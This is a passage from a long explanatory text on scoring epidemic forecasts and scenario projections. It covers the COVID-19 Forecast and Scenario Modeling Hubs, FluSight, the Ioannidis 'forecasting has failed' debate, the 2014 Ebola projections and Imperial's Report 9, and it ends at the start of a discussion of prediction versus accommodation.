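The test was also fairly easy for the machine-learning models. NeuralGCM had trained on every year of the test period. ACE2 had trained on 19 of the 34 years, and its developers had used five more to check it during development, which leaves only 2001–2010 as unseen data. Rucker and colleagues found that performance was much the same in training years and other years, which is somewhat reassuring. But NeuralGCM includes no greenhouse gases, so its warming came from the sea temperatures it was given. Because both models were given observed ocean conditions, the test could not show whether they would avoid the error in the tropical Pacific. It also did not include a climate warmer than the one they had trained on.

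## Scoring forecasts made weeks ahead: influenza and COVID-19

Weekly epidemic forecasts can be compared with thousands of outcomes a year. Errors in neighbouring weeks and places tend to be correlated, but reviewers still have enough data to measure the errors and check whether the stated uncertainty was accurate.

### Deaths: 28 models over 79 weeks

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the forecasts of weekly deaths that teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub between late April 2020 and late October 2021. Twenty-eight models had submitted often enough to qualify, including a no-change baseline and an ensemble that the Hub's organisers built each week from the teams' submissions. The study used the weighted interval score (WIS) for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, adjusted for teams that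 had skipped difficult weeks or places.

Eighteen models, including the ensemble, had less error than the baseline. The ensemble had 39 per cent less, the best result of all. These are some of the others:

| Model | Skill score against the baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.39 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.37 | 93% | 56% |
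| Karlen-pypm | 0.36 | 86% | 47% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.21 | 59% | 25% |
| Baseline (no change) | 0 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | −0.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | −2.17 | 87% | 46% |

The fourth row is for forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which were the most prominent early in the pandemic. Their 95 per cent intervals missed two in five outcomes, yet they beat the baseline comfortably because good medians and narrow intervals can offset the WIS penalty for overconfidence.

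For most of this period, the Hub's ensemble was the median of the individual models' forecasts at each probability level. If five models forecast 100, 110, 120, 150 and 900 deaths, the median is 120, while the one extreme forecast raises the average to 276. The ensemble gave the single best forecast less often than any other model. But it was the only model to rank in the better half of the field for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. The best individual model changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, so an official who had to choose a model in advance was better off with the ensemble.

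Combining models does not guarantee this. The last entry in the table has "ensemble" in its name and the worst skill score of the 28, although its coverage was fairly good. One would expect this from a model that is usually reasonable but occasionally wrong by a huge amount. A median also can't remove an error that all its members share. If all five models above had assumed that a wave would keep growing when it had just peaked, the median would have been wrong too.

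Errors were about 76 per cent larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The baseline's error grew faster, from 35.8 to 70.1, so 11 models beat it at one week and 19 at four. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week (the paper's abstract puts it at three to five times). Most of the increase in error came from failing to allow for new rises in deaths. Errors at eight weeks were not clearly smaller than errors at 20, which suggests that the forecasts had lost most of their predictive value within two months.

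### Why cases were harder

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, applied similar methods to 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases, made between July 2020 and December 2021 for the country, states and counties. Only 7 of 22 models beat the no-change baseline for states, and 11 did nationally. The abstract says that most of the forecasts beat it, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. No model's 50 per cent intervals contained more than 36 per cent of outcomes. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (2024), which used average percentage errors instead of WIS, likewise found that about two-thirds of the case models failed to beat an assumption of no change, and a third failed to beat a straight-line trend.

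The ensemble's case forecasts were worst when cases were climbing. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95 per cent intervals for the next week contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories. Coverage again fell below half as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases fell outside the 95 per cent interval in most places for every forecast from one to four weeks ahead.

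The imaginary town described earlier helps to explain why deaths were easier to forecast than cases. Suppose that 1 per cent of infected people die, three weeks after infection, and that 12,318 people are infected in week 4. About 123 people will die in week 7 whatever anyone does after week 4. But there will be 14,269 infections in week 7 if people carry on as before, and 3,447 if they halve their contacts. A forecast of deaths three weeks ahead can use infections that have already happened, while a forecast of cases depends on a guess about how people will behave.

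Real data are messier, since the risk of death changes and reports arrive late. But the mechanism seems right, because 24 of the 28 death models used reported cases as an input, and no comparably good early signal exists for cases. Lopez and colleagues add that French forecasts of hospital admissions, which also used local case counts, did well. Case counts give early warning only for as long as the delay between infection and death, so they cannot help a forecast of deaths 20 weeks ahead. Death forecasts are also less useful because by the time deaths are predictable, it is too late to prevent the infections that cause them. A health department deciding whether to act would much rather have good case forecasts.

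### How an average hides the turning points

A year contains many weeks in which little changes. If a model's 95 per cent intervals contain 97 per cent of outcomes in forty quiet weeks and 45 per cent in twelve weeks of rapid growth, its coverage for the year is

(40 × 0.97 + 12 × 0.45) / 52 = 0.85

That looks like mild overconfidence, although the model was badly wrong in most of the weeks when people needed it.

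Lopez and colleagues also scored the forecasts by phase of the epidemic, sorting the weeks in each state by the effective reproduction number. They called a week "increasing" if the number was at least 90 per cent likely to be above 1, and "decreasing" if it was at least 90 per cent likely to be below 1. They classed the weeks in between as peaks or troughs. Coverage was best in troughs. Teams confidently forecast a rise most often at peaks, when the rise was about to end. In increasing weeks, the baseline beat most of the teams because its intervals were wider, even though it always predicts no change.

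Death forecasts had a milder form of the same fault. In the individual waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models were generally too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell. The ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained less than 80 per cent of outcomes during the autumn 2020 wave in North Dakota and the Delta wave in Florida. They contained at least 95 per cent during waves in Louisiana and Michigan, but were too wide there to have been much help to a planner.

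Picking out the dramatic weeks afterwards risks the forecaster's dilemma, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses more often in them. But this can lower coverage only so far. Such a forecaster's 95 per cent intervals miss 5 per cent of all outcomes, so if increasing weeks make up a quarter of the total and every miss falls in them, coverage there is still 80 per cent. A few terrible weeks prove little, because many states can miss together in any one week. However, nearly all the case models also had coverage that was too low over the whole period, so they were overconfident, and the surges made this obvious.

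### Most models worse than a naive baseline?

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, scored death forecasts made four weeks ahead for 49 states in 2021 by 22 individual models from the same Hub, including the naive baseline. The baseline was more accurate than over three-quarters of the others and had the third-best score for handling uncertainty.

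Much of the disagreement is over what "accurate" means. For each state, Colonna and colleagues divided observed deaths by forecast deaths each week and took the geometric mean of these ratios, so that 1 is perfect. Suppose deaths rise from 100 to 200 and then fall back to 100 on successive forecast dates. The no-change model forecasts 100 when 200 die, then 200 when 100 die. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is 1, although both forecasts were off by 100 deaths. This measure shows whether a model forecasts consistently too high or too low but not how large its errors are, so a forecast that is always a few weeks behind will score well over a full wave. The study measured the scatter of the ratios separately and found the baseline relatively imprecise.

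The scores for uncertainty differed too. The study borrowed a method for judging human experts, which checks how often outcomes land in each of six bands of the forecast and multiplies the result by a score for narrowness. The first score can vary by several powers of ten, the second only by a factor of about three. A model with intervals as overconfident as IHME's in the table above can therefore do well on WIS but not under this method, where narrow intervals can't make up for poor calibration. At the customary 5 per cent threshold, a statistical test would reject the stated uncertainty of 16 of the 22 models. That test assumes independent weeks, but successive four-week forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, so it probably rejected too many.

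The four-week horizon can't explain the gap, because the models in the larger study did better against the baseline at four weeks than at one. The selection of models may matter a little. For instance, four of the 22 entries were variants from a single group.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Many models came closer to the outcome than a forecast of "no change" did, but most of them gave intervals that were too narrow. The accuracy matters more to a newspaper that wants one number for next month, while the narrow intervals matter more to a hospital manager who uses the upper end to decide how many beds to keep free.

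Both studies rated the CDC's ensemble highly. Colonna and colleagues also built their own ensemble, which gave more weight to models with better records. Its stated uncertainty passed their test in all 49 states, whereas the CDC's failed in 12. But they set the weights using the same 2021 outcomes they scored it against, which nobody can do in real time. When the Hub began weighting case models by past performance in February 2021, the result was no better than the simple median.

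### The charge that forecasting failed

In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, the best-known attack on epidemic forecasting, that forecasters had misled governments. They wrote that most hospitals kept largely empty wards, "expecting tsunamis that never came", while heart patients stayed at home and cancer treatment was delayed. They blamed poor data, models that assumed everyone mixes equally, small errors that compound in exponential growth, secret methods, groupthink and a fixation on COVID-19 deaths at the expense of every other harm. They thought such forecasting had survived earlier failures because its mistakes had seldom harmed most people.

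Ioannidis and colleagues used New York as their main example. State officials had warned that it might need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units. On 10 April the state had 18,569 people in hospital with the virus and 4,908 in intensive care. In late May Governor Andrew Cuomo said of the experts' projections, "They were all wrong." Ioannidis and colleagues argued that the forecasts had done direct harm. Expecting hospitals to overflow, the state ordered nursing homes on 25 March to accept COVID-19 patients, and hospitals discharged more than 4,500 such patients to them. More than 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes, but these totals don't show how many of them caught the virus because of the order.

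The 140,000 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It was the top of a range for an epidemic in which infections doubled about every three days, and New York closed most workplaces on 22 March. So it was closer to a projection whose condition was not met than to a forecast.

That excuse does not apply to the IHME model. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, examined its forecasts, made between 25 and 31 March, of intensive care bed use in New York on 1 April. The forecasts looked no more than a week ahead, and most of the patients concerned were already infected when they were made. The true number was still below the 95 per cent intervals, which were between 5,000 and 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April the model's forecasts were too low, and late that month it forecast that bed use would fall to zero by mid-May.

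Forecasts of deaths were also poor. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, found that actual daily deaths fell outside the first IHME model's 95 per cent intervals in between 51 and 76 per cent of states. For New York, Chin and colleagues compared four models' forecasts with the death counts the modellers had used and found only 10.2 per cent of forecasts within 10 per cent of the outcome. Coming within 10 per cent is a hard test, because daily counts depend on when offices file their reports. One data source recorded a negative number of deaths on 19 April. If reporting alone made the counts vary with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a forecaster who knew the true average would come within 10 per cent of the outcome only about 38 per cent of the time, which is still far more often than the four models did.

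### The replies, and Ioannidis's own estimates

Within days the statistician Andrew Gelman replied, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), that the IHME model had many problems and should not stand for more serious epidemic models. He put some of the blame on journalists who had reported its output uncritically. He also warned against judging forecasts by a single number. His example was the columnist John Fund, who had taken the upper ends of the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's ranges for past epidemics and treated them as failed predictions. (He disclosed that he had worked with one of the modellers at Imperial College London whose work he defended.)

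The paper's list of past failures includes a similar case, a prediction of up to 150,000 British deaths from mad cow disease. The paper also mentions that the range began at 50, close to the eventual number. The outcome fell within the range, so the forecast was not a miss, but a range that wide shows that the forecasters knew little.

The paper lists famous failures, so it doesn't give a failure rate, and it included at least one forecast prematurely. On 10 June 2020 Ashish Jha, then director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September even if deaths continued at 800 to 1,000 a day. Ioannidis and colleagues put this in their table of forecasts and noted that daily deaths had since dropped to about 516, though they left the final outcome open. Daily deaths then rose again, and the total passed 200,000 on 22 September, after averaging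 a little over 800 deaths a day since Jha spoke.

Gelman's sharpest criticism was that the first version of the paper did not mention Ioannidis's own forecast. On 9 April 2020, several American outlets quoted his estimate that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States "this season". Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises poor medical evidence, reported that 21,993 Americans had died by then, 1,921 of them that day. At that pace, the total would reach 40,000 in nine or ten days. By the end of June the death toll was about 122,700, three times the forecast's upper limit.

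A later version of the paper, dated 25 June, included a box in which Ioannidis called the estimate foolish and tried to explain it. He had not allowed for a broader definition of a COVID-19 death or for weekend delays in reporting, and he had not imagined that nursing homes were still unprotected. Several of these oversights are on the paper's own list of reasons why models fail. The box is to his credit, but it also weakens the suggestion that modellers in particular were at fault, because an expert working without a formal model had made the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction.

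Critics also faulted Ioannidis for the figure of 10,000 American deaths in an essay he published in March. He had assumed that 1 per cent of Americans would catch the virus and that 0.3 per cent of those would die. The same essay gave tens of millions of deaths worldwide as the other extreme, and Ioannidis and colleagues insisted that the two figures only illustrated how little anyone knew. *The Ioannidis Affair*, an opinion article in his defence to which Scientific American later attached corrections, makes the same argument. That seems fair, because the 10,000 was a projection from a stated assumption, though the assumption turned out to be wrong. He should still be scored on the April estimate, which was a forecast.

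Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, raised a different objection. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2020) explains that he objected in principle to basing decisions on single-number forecasts when the underlying process can produce extreme outcomes. Ioannidis and his co-authors answered that serious modellers forecast a whole distribution, not a single number. The Hub did require distributions, but the later evaluations found that these were usually too narrow.

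Ioannidis was right about the first wave, and right that forecasters claimed too much certainty. But his phrase "has failed" is too strong for what followed, at least for forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead. Over a year and a half, a simple ensemble's error on those forecasts was more than a third lower than the baseline's. Chin and colleagues recommended testing models in real time, by rules fixed in advance, before officials rely on them. The Hub had been collecting the forecasts needed for such tests since April 2020.

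### Influenza, and forecasting programs written by AI

Influenza forecasters had been working this way for longer, with an easier target. Influenza returns most winters, so even an average of past seasons is a sensible forecast. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models with such an average over the seven seasons to 2016/17. More than half consistently beat the average when forecasting influenza-like illness one to three weeks ahead. In 2017/18, one of the most severe seasons in years, an ensemble of 21 models beat all of its members and came second in the CDC's FluSight challenge. It weighted each model by its record in earlier seasons, which the COVID-19 teams could not do because they had no earlier seasons to learn from.

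The pandemic disrupted the seasonal pattern, and when FluSight resumed in 2021/22 its target was hospital admissions. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report that 6 of 23 models beat a no-change baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. It too had trouble when admissions changed quickly, so the weakness at turning points is not limited to new viruses. The increase from 6 to 12 does not prove that modellers had improved, because the set of models was different and a season with a long, steady rise and fall is much easier to forecast than one that stops and starts.

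Since then AI systems have begun to write forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google. A language model writes a program, the system scores it on past data, and the language model rewrites the more promising versions, over and over. In a test on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, 14 of the resulting models had less error than the CDC's ensemble and every individual team's model.

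Beating that ensemble is a real achievement, since few human teams have done so consistently. But the system was tested on a period whose outcomes were already known, while the Hub teams submitted their forecasts without knowing what came next, often from counts that health departments later revised. A system that tries a great many programs will also find some that fit a particular season by luck. Choosing among them using only earlier data guards against this, but the language model's training data may still have included information about the season.

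The remaining doubt is easy to settle by the standards of this subject. FluSight was still running in the 2025/26 season, and anyone can enter a program's forecasts each week alongside those of the human teams. One winter would give some thirty weeks of forecasts for every state, but all the states go through much the same wave, so it would take several winters to tell whether a model was better or just lucky.

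## Judging epidemic scenarios when people respond to them

A forecast of next month's deaths usually comes true or fails before people have changed their behaviour much. Governments also want to know what the next six months would look like with a lockdown, without one, or with a new vaccine. Modellers answer with projections, each based on its own scenario, and newspapers tend to quote the one in which nobody responds to the epidemic. That projection can almost never be checked against what happened, because people do respond, sometimes to the projection itself.

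Suppose people in the imaginary town halve their contacts because they read the projection of 20,170 infections in week 6, and only 5,866 infections occur that week. If half the town had already been immune, there would have been 7,142 infections without any change in behaviour. With rough case counts, it would be hard to tell whether caution had curbed a dangerous epidemic or the epidemic had been milder all along.

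A forecaster could try to allow for the response in advance. Suppose people are more careful when they expect more infections, so that the peak equals 20,000 minus 0.7 times the published forecast. A forecast of 20,000 would then produce a peak of 6,000, and a forecast of 6,000 a peak of 15,800. Only a forecast of about 11,800 would come true. But nobody knows the real value of the 0.7, which measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, quotes the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson on why so few models predict changes in behaviour: "we don't have a good quantitative and predictive understanding of them".

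### Ebola: 1.4 million cases that never came

In late September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the CDC published projections for the Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. They projected that the two countries would reach 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if growth continued without more help or changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. They estimated that health workers were reporting only about two cases in five, so they multiplied by 2.5 to get a total of 1.4 million.

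By 25 January 2015, five days after the projection's end date, the three countries had reported 22,092 cases, according to the CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015). The projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 25 times too high, and the ratio is somewhat higher without Guinea, which the projection did not cover. Dividing 1.4 million by the roughly 28,600 cases reported by the end of the epidemic gives 49, but this compares an estimate of all cases with a count of reported ones.

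Nearly all of that gap comes from assuming that growth would not change. Over the 112 days from 30 September to 20 January, the total grows 49-fold if it doubles every 20 days and 177-fold if it doubles every 15 days. The uncertainty in Liberia's doubling time alone therefore changed the projected total by a factor of more than three.

The condition had already begun to fail when the projection appeared. The CDC's November update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), later showed that new cases in Liberia had peaked in the week of 14–20 September. The projection was published a few days after that, so its publication can't have caused the decline there, although earlier warnings may have helped. Cases peaked later in Sierra Leone. The November update put that peak at 540 cases in the last week of October, but the December update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), moved it to 748 cases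 in mid-November.

Meltzer and colleagues had also published a scenario with control measures. It projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December, and burials were safe. This was much closer to what happened. In the week to 24 January, Sierra Leone confirmed an average of 11 cases a day, Guinea three and Liberia less than one. But the model was only partly successful, because Liberia's epidemic began to decline before most of the extra treatment beds had opened. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimated that the density of contacts in Liberia and Sierra Leone fell by about 19 per cent between the summer and the end of the year. That figure combines the effects of official measures and people's own caution.

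The fairest test of the no-action projection is its shortest-range forecast. Meltzer and colleagues expected 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September, and the World Health Organization counted about 6,300, so the projection was more than a quarter too high within days of appearing. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, reported that different models gave different answers about whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing down. A model with a fixed growth rate can't show an epidemic slowing, so its agreement with the early data was no evidence that growth would last.

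### Report 9 and its less quoted results

On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. They simulated individuals in households, schools and workplaces, assuming that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start, when nobody was immune, and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die.

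Imperial College London's Report 9 (March 2020) projected 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour spontaneously. The report called this scenario unlikely and said that people would very probably change their behaviour even without orders. Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the British figure without most of the model's detail. In the simulation, 81 per cent of people caught the virus. Multiplying that share by a fatality rate of 0.9 per cent and a population of 65 million gives about 474,000 deaths, about 7 per cent below the published figure.

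Ferguson and colleagues then projected deaths under two kinds of policy. The first would isolate cases, quarantine their households and keep over-70s apart from others for a few months, leaving about 250,000 dead in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. The second would switch stricter measures on when weekly intensive care cases passed a threshold, and off again when they fell. These are the projected British deaths over two years. The ranges cover thresholds from 60 to 400 cases a week, and each column makes a different assumption about how many people one person infects at the start.

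| Measures | 2.0 infected | 2.4 infected | 2.6 infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 410,000 | 510,000 | 550,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing | 44,000–47,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 110,000–120,000 |
| Case isolation, general distancing, closed schools and universities | 6,400–30,000 | 12,000–53,000 | 20,000–71,000 |
| All four | 5,600–26,000 | 8,700–39,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

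Britain's policy was closest to the bottom rows. It locked down in March 2020, relaxed in the summer and brought restrictions back in the autumn and winter, though ministers did not use the report's thresholds. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* quotes the Inquiry's estimate that an earlier lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England, or 48 per cent of the first wave. That implies about 48,000 deaths in a few months, which matches the highest two-year total in the last row. NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) puts deaths involving COVID-19 in the whole UK at more than 235,000 by the end of 2023, and roughly 190,000 of those came in the first two years. That two-year total exceeds every figure in the table that includes control measures, even though vaccines, which the simulations left out, saved many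 lives.

Report 9 was too optimistic about the scenarios that Britain came nearest to following, although critics usually accuse it of exaggerating. One reason is probably that it assumed the virus would spread too slowly. Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran the model later in 2020 and found that it would have forecast the first wave well if it had assumed that each infected person infected about 3.5 others at the start, well above the range in the table. New variants and the timing of the measures also mattered.

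The table also shows how much each result depends on the starting reproduction number. Raising it from 2.0 to 2.6 adds about a third to the deaths without measures but more than doubles them under the first package. The government had to choose between packages, so it relied on the estimates that were most sensitive to this uncertain input.

In the United States about 970,000 people had died by March 2022, not far below the 1.1 to 1.2 million projected for the milder policy. That was largely a coincidence, since the scenario involved one fairly short epidemic, whereas the country went through several waves, new variants and a vaccination campaign. Ferguson and colleagues were more accurate about the general course of events. They projected that infections would rise again once measures were relaxed, as happened in Britain in the autumn of 2020.

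### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Individual cases can support almost any verdict on scenario projections. The best systematic test is *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023). The Hub was a companion to the Forecast Hub, with projections that ran months ahead instead of weeks. It released 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks under a shared set of four scenarios. The scenarios usually varied two uncertain factors, each at two levels, such as low or high vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

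The Hub's ensemble dropped the most extreme of the models' probabilities and averaged the rest. If one model projects 90 to 110 admissions and another projects 190 to 210, this method keeps both ranges. Averaging the endpoints of the ranges would instead give 140 to 160, which matches neither projection.

Howerton and colleagues first checked whether each pair of low and high assumptions bracketed what happened. If the low scenario assumed that 70 per cent of people would be vaccinated and the high one 80 per cent, for example, any true figure between them would count. They had data to check 19 of the 28 pairs, and 14 of those bracketed the true figure.

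They then looked for the projections whose conditions had roughly held. Of 400 weeks, they removed 79 that came after an unforeseen variant had reached half of US infections, and another 29 because the data ended before the last projections did. For the remaining 292 weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the records, or two scenarios when the records did not show which was closer. They chose scenarios by their assumptions rather than by how accurate the projections had been, which kept the test fair.

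These are the ensemble's results, with skill scores calculated from WIS:

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill against no change | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Skill against four-week-ahead forecasts | −0.48 | −0.41 | −1.04 |
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The projections were clearly more accurate than a baseline that assumed no change, but that baseline is easy to beat over several months of a pandemic. They were less accurate than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble, which had much fresher data for most weeks. A health department planning in July for the winter can't use forecasts made in November, so this comparison shows how much accuracy it gives up by planning early. The individual models were badly overconfident, and the ensemble corrected about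 two-thirds of this.

Turning points were hard to predict here too. The ensemble's median correctly showed whether the numbers were rising, flat or falling 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. It identified only 24 per cent of the rises.

Unforeseen variants made the assumptions invalid in half of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub withheld one further round because Omicron had arrived before its release. After that, the organisers included hypothetical new variants in the scenarios, which kept them valid for longer.

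Good assumptions did not guarantee good projections. In two rounds before the Delta wave, the scenarios' assumptions spanned Delta's actual transmissibility, but the projections still missed the wave's timing and size and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people relaxed during a quiet early summer. Over all the rounds, the scenarios with the most accurate assumptions gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some of the other projections must have done well despite less accurate assumptions.

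The rounds in the first Omicron wave performed best, and for cases and hospital admissions they beat the four-week-ahead forecasts. Early data from South Africa had informed the assumptions, and Howerton and colleagues think that fairly steady behaviour made the wave easier to project. They could not test the assumptions about distancing in the first four rounds because they found no adequate data on compliance. The evaluation therefore provides the least evidence on how people respond, which is the main difficulty in judging scenarios.

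### Omicron in England: the condition held

Modellers in Britain faced the same variant in December 2021. England had light restrictions called Plan B, which included working from home and wearing masks in many places. SPI-M-O, the committee of modellers that advised the government, estimated what would happen with no further measures. A government briefing published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gave the committee's consensus as a peak of 600,000 to 2 million infections, 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day.

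Ministers in England added no measures to Plan B, so the government followed the policy assumed in the scenario that had alarmed it, which is unusual. Hospital admissions peaked below 3,000 a day and average deaths peaked below 300 a day, both below the scenario's range.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the projections overstated severity more than infections. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that an estimated 5 million people in the UK were infected at the peak. If an infection lasts about ten days, that means some 500,000 new infections a day, not far below the projected range. The projections implied between 1 death per 1,000 infections (600 out of 600,000) and 3 per 1,000 (6,000 out of 2 million), while the actual figure was about 0.6 per 1,000 or less. These ratios are crude because deaths trail infections by weeks.

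The dispute began before the outcome was known. On Twitter, Fraser Nelson, then editor of the Spectator, asked Graham Medley, a co-chair of SPI-M-O, why a widely reported model from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had no scenario in which Omicron was milder than Delta. Medley answered that modellers generally model what they are asked to, and that decision-makers are mostly interested in situations that require a decision. Critics took this as an admission that the government saw only scenarios that supported restrictions.

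The modellers had a reasonable defence. Nobody knew Omicron's severity in mid-December, and the briefing listed it among the uncertainties. People also became more careful without being told to, and in January SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2022) was released alongside a University of Bristol paper on how voluntary caution affected the size of the wave. The London model's total was less wrong than the committee's peaks. It projected 25,000 to 75,000 deaths in England by the end of April, and East Devon Watch reports more than 30,000 in the whole UK from November to June.

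Still, the critics were right about the missing scenario. A milder variant was plausible, and a minister weighing a lockdown needed to know how much depended on it. The American Hub included different levels of severity in its Omicron scenarios at about the same time, and those rounds were its best.

### What the Inquiry found

Hallett considers modelling essential but concludes that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios. Her main example is from autumn 2020, when modellers drafted "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, meaning the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. The government publicly used them to justify England's second lockdown. When deaths stayed below the levels in the scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that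 the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions".

Hallett wants governments to prepare a short course in modelling for ministers and officials, to be taught at the start of an emergency. That would help, but the wording of the Omicron briefing also caused confusion. It stated that sticking to Plan B "would mean" the peaks it listed, which sounds like a forecast to anyone who expects the government to stick to Plan B.

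Modellers' guesses about politics also affected which scenarios ministers saw. The epidemiologist John Edmunds told the Inquiry that in early March 2020 he and his colleagues spent too little time on lockdowns because they were not sure that politicians would accept them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had the same difficulty with its own numbers. In its public summary, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), it wrote that modelling "shows" that an earlier lockdown would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented modelling, according to its *Inquiry Module Reports*.

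### What an assessor can still do

An assessor can choose to score only the scenarios that came close to happening, as Howerton and colleagues did. This keeps the projections as published, but it never scores the no-action projection, which is often the one that moves governments. It also gives modellers several chances to be right. The British death totals in Report 9 ran from 5,600 to 550,000, so at least one would have been close to almost any outcome. The assessor therefore has to pick the scenario whose assumptions best match what people did, and records of that are poor.

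Another option is to rerun the model with the true inputs, which Howerton and colleagues suggest as a complement to their own method. This requires the original code, and Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*, released the files that reproduce Report 9's tables. The true inputs are harder to find. Scientists can correct climate projections for forcing because they measure greenhouse gases separately from temperature. Nobody measures infectious contacts separately from the epidemic, so modellers mostly infer them from cases and deaths. The Edinburgh team chose its figure of 3.5 by asking which value would have matched the epidemic, so the good fit that followed was a hindcast with a tuned input. A rerun can also make a model look better than it was, because the virus's initial rate of spread is a scientific estimate, and an assessor who corrects it removes a modelling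 error from the score.

Testing the parts separately avoids some of this. Report 9 assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die, and a large antibody survey in England later found about the same share among people outside care homes. The report's assumption about the initial spread did not hold up. Independent estimates of a part can also disagree. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* puts the effective reproduction number above 2.3 in Liberia and Sierra Leone until mid-October, while *Understanding Ebola* cites a United Nations figure of about 1.4 for the whole epidemic in September. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the mid-September peak in new cases in Liberia. A model with accurate parts can still be wrong, because it also has to combine them correctly and allow for whatever people do next. The Scenario Modeling Hub's assumptions bracketed Delta's transmissibility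 in the two rounds that scored worst.

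## Weighing successful predictions against fits to past data

When researchers in Edinburgh reran Report 9's model, it matched Britain's first wave because they had searched for a starting reproduction number that made it fit. Most people would have been more impressed if Ferguson's team had published the same curve in March 2020. To test that reaction, suppose two models fit the same observations equally closely, but modellers tuned one to those observations and built the other without them. Do the observations support the untuned model more strongly?

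Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether successful predictions support a theory more than fits to past data do. William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on the dispute, also gives John Maynard Keynes's explanation of why prediction looks better than it is. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for proposing it, and Keynes thought that the extra support comes from those reasons, not from the timing.

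### How a perfect fit can be worthless

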